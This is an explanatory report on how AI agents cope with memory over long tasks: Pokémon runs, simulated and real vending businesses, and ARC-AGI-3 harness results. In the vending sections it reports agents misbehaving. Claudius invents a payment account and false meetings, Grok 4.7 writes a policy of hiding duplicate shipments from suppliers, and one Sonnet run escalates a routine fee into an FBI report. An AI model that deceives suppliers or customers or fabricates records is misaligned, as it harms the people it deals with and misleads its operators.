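In February 2025 Anthropic began a public stream called Claude Plays Pokémon, in which an agent with written notes spends weeks or months trying to finish Pokémon Red, a Game Boy role-playing game. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, wins badges from eight gym leaders, crosses a cave called Victory Road and beats a final group of opponents. The average person finishes in about 26 hours.

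No model of the time could hold a whole run in its context window. Claude Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). By early 2026 it had taken 230,000 steps, each a round of reasoning followed by an action, so the window had room for less than one token per step.

### Claude's screen, tools and knowledge file

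David Hershey of Anthropic took up the project as a sideline around June 2024. The blog post *Claude Plays Pokemon* describes the harness that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used in early 2025. At each step, the model received its instructions, its knowledge file and the recent history. It could press buttons, use a navigation tool to walk to a point on the current screen, or edit the knowledge file.

After each move, the harness returned a screenshot marked to show where the player could walk. It also returned text from the game's memory listing the player's coordinates, money, badges and items, and each creature's health and moves. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that Hershey added this data because Claude often misread the screen.

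The knowledge file had sections for current status, progress, objectives and inventory, and Claude could add, change or delete entries. When the history passed a set number of turns, Claude wrote a summary. The harness then deleted the history, started a new one with that summary, and left the knowledge file unchanged. A second model then checked the file for contradictions, gaps and outdated entries, and gave Claude feedback.

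A machine-made Summify summary of a talk by Hershey gives limits of 30 messages before each summary and 8,000 tokens for the notes file. If that is right, Claude had to fit everything it needed to keep into about 6,000 words.

### From three badges to the end of the game

Most information about the later runs comes from people who watched the stream. The fullest accounts are *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), which Julian Bradshaw edited and a friend mostly wrote. Both accounts describe single runs, so small differences between models may be due to luck.

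| Model | Date | Furthest point | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Third badge | About 35,000 |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | May to September 2025 | No further in the story | – |
| Opus 4.5 | From November 2025 | Eight badges, then stuck in Victory Road | 230,000 |
| Opus 4.6 | From February 2026 | Stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there |
| Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | Finished the game | Not comparable |

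Claude's Pokémon runs suggest that an agent can keep going for a long time without making progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, an early cave, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it publicized a session in which the model played alone for 24 hours, according to iPhone in Canada's *Anthropic's Claude 4 AI Plays Pokémon Red Solo for 24 Hours* (2025). On the public stream, the Claude 4 models reached the old sticking points faster but got no further.

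The early models wrote plenty of notes but rarely seemed to use them. The harness put the knowledge file into every prompt, so the models had the facts in context but still failed to act on them. Opus 4.5 was much better at using its notes, and could usually follow a route again once it had written it down.

### Gemini finishes first

On March 28, 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red. The model finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours. Google describes the run in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Zhang kept changing the harness during this first run, then left it fixed for a second, which took 406.5 hours. The second run also used a newer version of the model, so the shorter time can't be attributed to the better harness alone.

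| | Claude, early 2025 | Gemini, final harness |
|---|---|---|
| Map of explored areas | Only what Claude wrote down | The harness recorded every explored tile, its type and the number of visits |
| Finding a route | A tool for points on the current screen | A second copy of Gemini, which planned paths of up to 150 actions |
| Boulder puzzles | No special help | Another copy of Gemini, with the rules in its prompt |
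| Old history | A summary after a set number of turns | A summary every 100 turns, compressed again every 1,000 |
| Lasting notes | The knowledge file | Goals, summaries and the automatic map |
| Review | A second model checked the file after each summary | Another copy of Gemini criticized the play every 25 turns |

The automatic map probably mattered most for memory. Claude had to choose which places to write down and could get them wrong, while Gemini's harness recorded them automatically. Zhang added the boulder tool only after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road and slowed down on the others. On the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang denies giving hints for particular areas but warns against comparing the two models directly.

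The model still made a difference. In the same harness, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simpler paths.

Google reports that when Gemini 2.5 Pro's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This happened long before the window was full, which fits Epoch's finding that the usable lengths of the model's March and May versions were far below the advertised window.

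Google calls the observation anecdotal and gives no counts. The cause is also uncertain, as it is with long coding sessions, because a hard puzzle could lead to both a long history and poor play.

### Searching for the tea

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In FireRed and LeafGreen, remakes of Red and Blue, the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original games. Gemini mixed up the two versions. Several times it concluded that it needed the tea, and it spent many hours searching for it or trying to give it to the guard.

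The mistake came from the model's weights, but the notes helped it persist. Google attributes such fixations partly to the goals the agent set itself. A goal stays in the prompt at every step, and summaries repeat it. After the harness clears the old history, the model can no longer check why it adopted the goal. Failing to find the tea wouldn't prove that it wasn't in the game either, since it could be somewhere the agent hadn't looked.

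Google calls the severe form of this problem "context poisoning". False information spreads through the goals and summaries and can take a very long time to remove. The reviewing copy of Gemini was a weak safeguard because it read the same context, and Google says this reviewer caused some of the fixations itself. For the second run, the prompt told Gemini to play like a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. That seems to have prevented several such errors, though it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge.

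A model can also delete good notes after drawing a false conclusion. While stuck in the Mt. Moon cave, Claude 3.7 Sonnet deliberately let all its creatures faint, which sends the player back to a healing station called a Pokémon Center. Engadget reports that Claude then wrongly concluded it had made it through the cave, so it deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon.

### A note that outlasted 112,000 steps

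The best example of a note that worked comes from Opus 4.5. In the Safari Zone, it collected one essential item but left without another, the Gold Teeth, which lay nearby and which it had mentioned earlier. The player has to trade the teeth for the ability to push boulders, which is needed to get through Victory Road.

Claude then spent about 112,000 steps in the Pokémon Mansion before working out that it had to go back. Using its stored notes, it got there quickly and recovered from its bad planning. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* points out that a mistake like this would have ended the run for many earlier models.

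Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* shows how much the notes improved. An early model recorded that Weedle, a caterpillar-like creature, is poisonous. At the same step count, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from its failures, including that the bag holds only 20 items, so it should throw out what it didn't need before entering a dungeon. Another entry recorded that a basement wall was solid along its whole length, and gave the step at which the model had confirmed this.

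That last note could save hours of walking into the same wall. If it were wrong, it could keep the model stuck for just as long, because a model that relies on the note has no reason to test the wall again. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that a single false assumption in the notes could delay Claude by days.

A model can also delete useful notes when it tidies its files. One viewer recalls that Opus 4.6 wrote down what the floor switches in Victory Road look like and used the note on later puzzles, until it deleted the note during a cleanup.

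### Memory, eyesight or planning?

Many of Claude's worst delays had little to do with memory. Opus 4.5 spent four days and about 8,000 steps circling the fourth gym, and at one point tried to cut through the roof. The way in was to cut down a small tree. It gave up, completed another part of the game and came back more than 13,000 steps later, when it found the tree almost at once.

In the Silph Co. building, Claude Opus 4.5 needed a key card that was on the floor. Finding it took more than 50,000 steps, mainly because the model often failed to see items on the ground and dismissed those it did see as worthless. Memory added to the problem, because the building's many floors made it hard to keep track of where it had searched. Claude's trouble in the Pokémon Mansion was closer to a true memory failure. Switches there open some barriers and close others, and Claude kept making wrong connections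 between switches and barriers and writing them down.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both got stuck on the switches in Victory Road. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes this to their poor vision, and Opus 4.7, which has better vision, recognized the switches. But one commenter says Opus 4.6 could see that the tile looked different and dismissed it as decoration, which would make this a failure of reasoning.

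Gemini's run is better evidence on memory because the harness supplied much of the screen's content as text. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, Gemini played about as well as before, so trouble interpreting images is unlikely to explain the search for the tea or the repeated actions.

The models also read walkthroughs of these games in training, which makes it harder to tell how much their notes help. *The Brave Wanderer* compares Claude's first 2,000 actions in FireRed with its first 2,000 in a fan-made game that has no walkthrough in the training data. The model and harness were the same. In FireRed, Claude won the first badge and covered what would take a person about two and a half to three hours. In the unfamiliar game, it covered 40 to 60 minutes' worth. This is one run of each, and the games differ in other ways, but Claude clearly needed its notes for more when it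 didn't already know the plot.

Even the Claude runs are hard to compare. Over time, Hershey removed the reviewing model, much of the general advice and some limits on the memory files. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a zoom tool and a way to save screenshots for later. Opus 4.7 could also enter more button presses in one step, so its step count is hardly comparable with those of the other runs.

Opus 4.7 also had some luck. It threw away the item that teaches Dig, a move earlier Claudes had used to escape caves when stuck, which undid their progress on the puzzles inside. But it also wrote good notes on the boulder puzzles and could solve them again quickly. Nobody has run the older models in the new harness, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

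### Later games, with more help and with less

OpenAI's models finished the game much faster. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that o3 took 18,184 steps and GPT-5 took 6,470. GPT-5.1 later finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, about three times as long as a person takes. Its harness included a navigation tool and a map that filled in as the model explored, on which it could place markers. Claude had spent much of its effort and much of its notes on mapping, navigating and marking locations.

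The Gemini harness later finished Crystal and a hard version of Pokémon Yellow too, according to Gitpedia's *Continual harness*. People had improved that harness by hand between and during runs. *Continual Harness* (Karten et al., 2026) automates this work by having the agent revise its own harness while it plays, without restarting the game.

Help can go much further. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a model that only picks from a list of choices and isn't a language model. It finished the game in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 guiding it when it got stuck.

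In other 2026 runs, the models instead had less help. Around March, Gemini finished Blue without the automatic map, the ready-made route planner or the boulder tool. Its harness was roughly comparable to Claude's, although it could write its own programs to find routes. In June, Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed on its own. Anthropic said the model had used only what it could see on the screen, but *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* notes that the company did not publish a step count or the details of the set-up.

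GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions the run, which the GPT_Plays_Pokemon channel streamed, and describes the harness as "vision-only". The model therefore had to read the screen without the text from the game's memory that Claude and Gemini had needed in 2025. But OpenAI doesn't say how the harness handled old history or what notes the model could keep, so the run is much stronger evidence of better vision than of better memory.

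## Running a shop for months: Vending-Bench and Project Vend

Pokémon runs test a model's vision and knowledge of the game as well as its memory. Running a simulated vending machine requires neither vision nor knowledge of the game. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built one because each task in the business is easy but doing them all for months is hard. Many scenarios of dangerous AI also require the AI to earn money. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave nine language models and one person the same machine to run.

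### Five hundred dollars and a daily fee

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. It searches the web for wholesalers, then emails them to ask what they sell and to place orders. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies from real information about each company, and the goods arrive a few days later. A second model, the sub-agent, stands in for a human helper who stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, variety, weekday, season and weather. Most actions move the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

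A run lasted 2,000 messages, or ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. It typically used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time. Most of those tokens were probably the same history sent repeatedly, so the agent had far less than 25 million tokens of events to remember. If half the messages came from the model, a run made 1,000 requests of up to 30,000 tokens each, or at most 30 million tokens in total.

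The 30,000-token limit came from the harness, which gave the model only the most recent part of its history. For anything older, the agent had a scratchpad, a store of labelled values and a database that it could search by meaning, with no set limit on size. It had to decide what to write there and when to look it up.

The table gives results from five runs per model and one human run. Net worth is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. The last two columns give the average day sales stopped for good and the average day the history reached the harness's limit.

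| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Sales stopped (day) | History full (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | Never (67 days played) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
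| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more money than the human on average, but only three of its five runs ended with a gain. In its best run, it tracked stock and daily sales for each product and noticed that weekends were busier, which the human had missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing. The human had five hours and no practice, and made only one attempt, so we don't know how much human results would vary. Backlund and Petersson expect them to vary much less than the model's, but their main evidence is the participant's opinion that going bankrupt would be very unlikely.

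### A late delivery and a report to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered when they had not arrived, told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and got errors. It also treated ten days without a sale as failure, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives about a "critical system failure", and announced that the business had closed.

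The simulation kept charging its $2 daily fee, which Sonnet reported to the FBI as an automated cyber financial crime. Whenever the model replied without using a tool, the harness sent a standard message telling it to continue its mission, and Sonnet answered that the business was dead and now purely a matter for law enforcement. Later replies cited the laws of physics. Sonnet still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days or to buy stock and start again.

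Most of the failures began the same way. When an agent places an order, it gets an email with an expected delivery date. The agent tries to stock the machine on the morning of that day, but the goods may not arrive until the afternoon. Waiting, or checking the inventory again later, would have solved the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked once, concluded that the supplier had cheated it, and sent legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

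Forgetting is an unlikely cause of that first mistake, because the email was recent and the model had usually read the date correctly. It drew the wrong conclusion from the date. One run of Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered more than 800 messages after declaring that the business had failed, when the model reread the date of an old email and inferred that its goods had arrived.

### Did the full window cause the collapses?

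Backlund and Petersson tested one version of the memory explanation, that the models failed because their input was getting longer. If so, sales should have stopped while the history was still growing. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average after the history had reached its limit (for Sonnet, 51 days after). For the other two, Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro, they stopped well before. Across the nine models, the day sales stopped and the day the history reached its limit had a correlation of only 0.167.

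The correlation is the weakest part of this argument. It rests on nine averages, and without Gemini 2.0 Pro it rises to 0.81. Even a strong correlation would not show that full windows cause collapses, since a model that does more each day will fill its window sooner and may also make its first serious mistake sooner. The dates are better evidence. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, when its history was typically far below the limit, so a collapse doesn't require a full window. Sonnet's 51 extra days show that a full window doesn't immediately cause a collapse either.

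Memory could still have contributed in two ways. First, 30,000 tokens is already a long input for models of that period, though well below their advertised windows of 100,000 to two million. Most of the models in NoLiMa lost more than half their accuracy by 32,000 tokens. A history that stays at that length could make mistakes more likely every day without causing a collapse on any particular day. Second, the harness starts dropping old messages once the history is full. An agent that fails because it has lost an old supplier's address would also fail after the window fills, which is the order of events in seven of the nine rows. The claim in the body of the paper, that growing input can't be the only explanation, is therefore safer than the abstract's suggestion that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits".

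In a second experiment, GPT-4o mini ran the business with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, five times each, and did worse with more. If lost history had been the main problem, 60,000 tokens should have helped. The agents with little history didn't use their notes noticeably more than the others, so better note-taking doesn't explain the result. The result fits the evidence that longer inputs make models less reliable. But the differences could easily be luck, because each setting had only five runs and only two of this model's five standard runs ended with a gain.

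### A window full of failure

The content of the history may have mattered more than its length. After a few days of panic, much of Sonnet's context window was filled with its own emails about a failed business, and a model tends to continue in the style of the text before it. Trimming can make this worse because it removes the ordinary days at the start first. In o3-mini's worst run, the model began writing its tool calls as plain sentences, which the harness couldn't execute. It did this for about 1,300 messages, each of which added another example of the wrong format to its context. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because nobody tested it by deleting the bad part of the history and letting the model continue.

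The notes gave little protection. Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never read any of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money, which a single balance check would have shown.

### Claude's shop in San Francisco

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

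The full history of the shop would not have fitted in the context window, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes on things like the shop's current balances and projected cash flow.

The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply after an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others made similar requests. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. It also gave discount codes to people who argued for them, and gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

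Most of these were errors of judgement, because Claudius had the relevant facts or could easily have found them. It quoted prices for the cubes without doing any research. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and continued to after a customer pointed this out. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

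It is harder to tell whether memory was to blame for the discounts. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they were 99% of its customers. Claudius conceded the point, said it would end the discount codes, and was offering them again within days. It may have lost track of the decision, or remembered it and given in to the next person who asked. Anthropic says that learning and memory were "substantial challenges" in this phase, but doesn't say which errors they caused. For a time Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A saved note with the right account number might have prevented that, if Claudius had looked at it.

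In one episode, Claudius wrote a false event into its notes. On March 31, it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded a meeting with that team that never took place, in which it was supposedly told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. False notes could delay an agent playing Pokémon for days, but this one gave Claudius an explanation it could accept, and it went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

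### What the second phase changed

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a longer second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Several of the new tools reduced what the agent had to remember. A customer database kept track of orders, deliveries and suppliers, and the inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could also set itself reminders. The automatic map had helped Gemini in a similar way in Pokémon. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. It compares such procedures to "institutional memory", since an agent that follows them applies the lesson of an old mistake even if it has no record of making it.

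A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. The executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

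No one can say how much of the improvement came from the memory tools, because the models, tools and prompts all changed, and the staff were getting tired of trying to trick the shop. A database would not fix most of the remaining errors. Claudius and its executive were ready to sign a contract setting the price of onions months ahead, which US law forbids. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

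### A simulated year, with few collapses at the top

Andon Labs used what it had learned from its real machines to build a harder simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a full year and scores the final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs puts the output at 60 to 100 million tokens. That would be at least 10,000 tokens per message, so the figure probably includes message history that the model rereads.

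The Vending-Bench 2 harness apparently still trims the model's history. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an outside summary of the benchmark, puts the limit at 69,000 tokens, a small fraction of the million-token windows that leading models now have.

The balances below are averages over several runs that each started with $500, and all but the smallest are rounded to the nearest $100. The balances for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The others come from the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

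| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. In the first benchmark, every model's tool use declined over time. If the 69,000-token limit is right, the new result suggests more strongly than the 2025 correlation did that a short window does not by itself make an agent collapse. However, the models and their note tools improved at the same time, so the change can't be attributed to either alone.

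*AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark with several vending sites, makes the fair objection that a leaderboard's final totals reveal little about why an agent did well or badly. In Vending-Bench 2, much of the difference between agents comes from how cheaply they buy stock, either by bargaining or by finding better suppliers. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what the leader made.

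Models still misremember things. Andon Labs says they get prices wrong this way "all the time", so it calls a false price a lie only if the true price was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Bad conduct can also persist through a model's notes. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers.

Fable 5.2's poor result shows that one score can have many causes. 新智元, relaying a post by Andon Labs, lists poor memory among the model's weaknesses, along with small orders that earned no bulk discount and weak bargaining that left it paying 40% more for the same goods. The model also suspected throughout that it was in a test. It recalled reading the Vending-Bench paper and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of the result.

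In its newest test, Andon Labs replaced simulated customers with real ones. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 online businesses that AI agents invented and ran, all of which lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ran five each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Astra ranked first because its businesses lost the least, an average of $89 each, though they made no sales. Claude's five businesses made 11 sales and lost about $200 each. The agents could not contact strangers to find customers, and 77 hours is a short time for any new business to turn a profit. It is also too short to test whether an agent can remember what it learned weeks earlier.

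## ARC-AGI-3: the same model with and without its earlier reasoning

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games test memory more cleanly than Claude's shop did, because OpenAI and others have run the same model on the same games while changing what it could remember. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, launched the games in March 2026.

### Games without instructions

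At each turn the model receives a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. It replies with a numbered action or a click on a cell, then gets a new grid. It gets no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). It has to find out by trial what it controls, what the other shapes do and what completes a level. People can solve all of the games, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

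The score, relative human action efficiency, compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the baseline, and it loses points for wasted moves even on levels it completes. The baseline is demanding enough that OpenAI estimates the average human tester would have scored 48%.

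Anyone can use the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total, to develop and tune a harness. ARC Prize tests leading models on a separate semi-private set, which it shows only to the companies whose models it is testing. Scores on the two sets are not interchangeable, and it isn't clear which set is harder. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, but a commenter in the forum thread *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* quotes the launch report as calling the public set "materially easier" than the private one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public games were easier for at least that model.

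### What GPT-5.6 Sol lost between moves

Those scores puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed. When its researchers looked at the attempts in July 2026, they saw the model spend a long time on each action and learn very little. They traced much of this to two features of ARC Prize's harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose a game has a white square that the player controls, and touching a yellow cell opens a gap in a wall. After a few moves, the model works out both facts and plans a route through the gap. The next request contains the past moves, the grids and some brief notes, but not the reasoning, so the model has to work out again which of 4,096 cells matter, which shape it controls and why it went to the yellow cell. It may also repeat an experiment, because the record includes the action but not the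 idea it was meant to test.

Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Nearly all of that text was grids, and a full-size grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 42 of them. Once the harness drops the grid that showed the gap opening, the model can't work out the rule again from the record and has to rediscover it by playing, unless a surviving note contains it.

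Sol kept neither its conclusions nor the old grids for long, and each loss made the other worse. A model can do without some of the grids if it keeps its conclusions, and it can rebuild its conclusions, with extra work, if it still has all the grids.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning between requests, and the other uses compaction instead of dropping old messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

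The 38.3% figure is for both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. OpenAI also trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the standard harness both limited what Sol could remember and differed from the conditions it was trained in. Some of the gain may come from removing that mismatch. Even so, both changes affect only what the model carries forward, which makes this about as close to a pure test of memory as any agent experiment in 2025 and 2026.

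### Does the harness count as part of the model?

ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness on purpose. The Decoder reported at the launch that the official leaderboard gives every model the same instructions and no custom software. The foundation wants to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into building a system for one task, and it argues that a future general AI should not need outside help with a new task. As an example, it cited Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 97.1% on a game it knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one when using a hand-made harness.

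OpenAI replied that no benchmark measures a model in isolation, and that discarding the reasoning is also a design choice, one its customers don't encounter in ChatGPT or Codex. It recommended comparing models under the settings companies actually use.

Chollet largely accepted this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Testers still could not use harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but they could use general settings available to every customer if they reported the settings and the cost. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when each company's model runs under different settings.

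I think that is too concessive to neither side, but the example of Opus 4.6 does not really bear on OpenAI's complaint.

That harness contained human knowledge of a particular game, while retained reasoning contains only what the model worked out for itself. Human testers also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI's case is weaker for ranking companies, because a model's score then depends partly on how well its maker manages context.

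ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result, which it says "answer different evaluation questions". One kind comes from its standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other comes from a provider adapter, which uses the company's own context management and can preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

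### GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the model's scores on the semi-private set with and without its earlier reasoning. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100. The bottom row comes from Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
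|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| None | – | 96.7% | – | – |

ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences between the adapter scores mean little. On the standard harness, the score depends heavily on reasoning effort. This fits OpenAI's account of Sol, in which a model benefits from thinking harder at every move if it has to interpret the game again each time instead of keeping its earlier conclusions. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

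The 96.7% with reasoning turned off is harder to explain. The model should then have little private reasoning to retain, so the gain probably comes from how the adapter keeps and compacts the rest of the conversation, including anything the model writes openly before it acts.

Constantin's headline overstates the harness's contribution. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score used the adapter and Sol's used the standard harness. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. That difference of about 55 points is larger than the 37 points the adapter added to Astra's score.

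### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize published its results for the year on December 4. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores for the newest models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% in ARC Prize's tests, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. The games no longer separate the best models when run with an adapter, but they still do on the standard harness, where Claude leads.

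That lead could mean that Claude Fable 5.2 is better at choosing what to write down or better at working out a game again from a few grids and sparse notes, and the score doesn't show which.

The foundation also runs a competition, with its own private games, for open-source systems that work offline. Tufa Labs won it with a score of 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

### Memory, programs and supervision

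Much of the publicity about harnesses concerns systems that add more than memory. Schema, which Zeng and colleagues built, makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026) describes a simpler setup by Jeremy Berman, a developer. He gave models an ordinary coding environment, a command for making moves and a file that logged the game so far, and did not ask them to write programs.

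Both used GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, so their results can stand beside OpenAI's.

| Harness | What the model has | Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Earlier reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Berman's | A log of the game and a coding environment | 73.7% |
| Schema | A program of the game, checked against its history | 95.35% |

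If each row of the table is read as a step up from the one before, memory settings alone account for 25 of the 82 points. The rest came with tools that combine memory with other kinds of help. The steps are approximate because Berman ran Sol at a lower reasoning effort than OpenAI did, and Schema reran at maximum effort any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The Schema team's later paper, *Schema* (2026), reports 86.1% to 99.2% across four configurations, compared with 1.2% to 20.2% for the same models on the basic harness.

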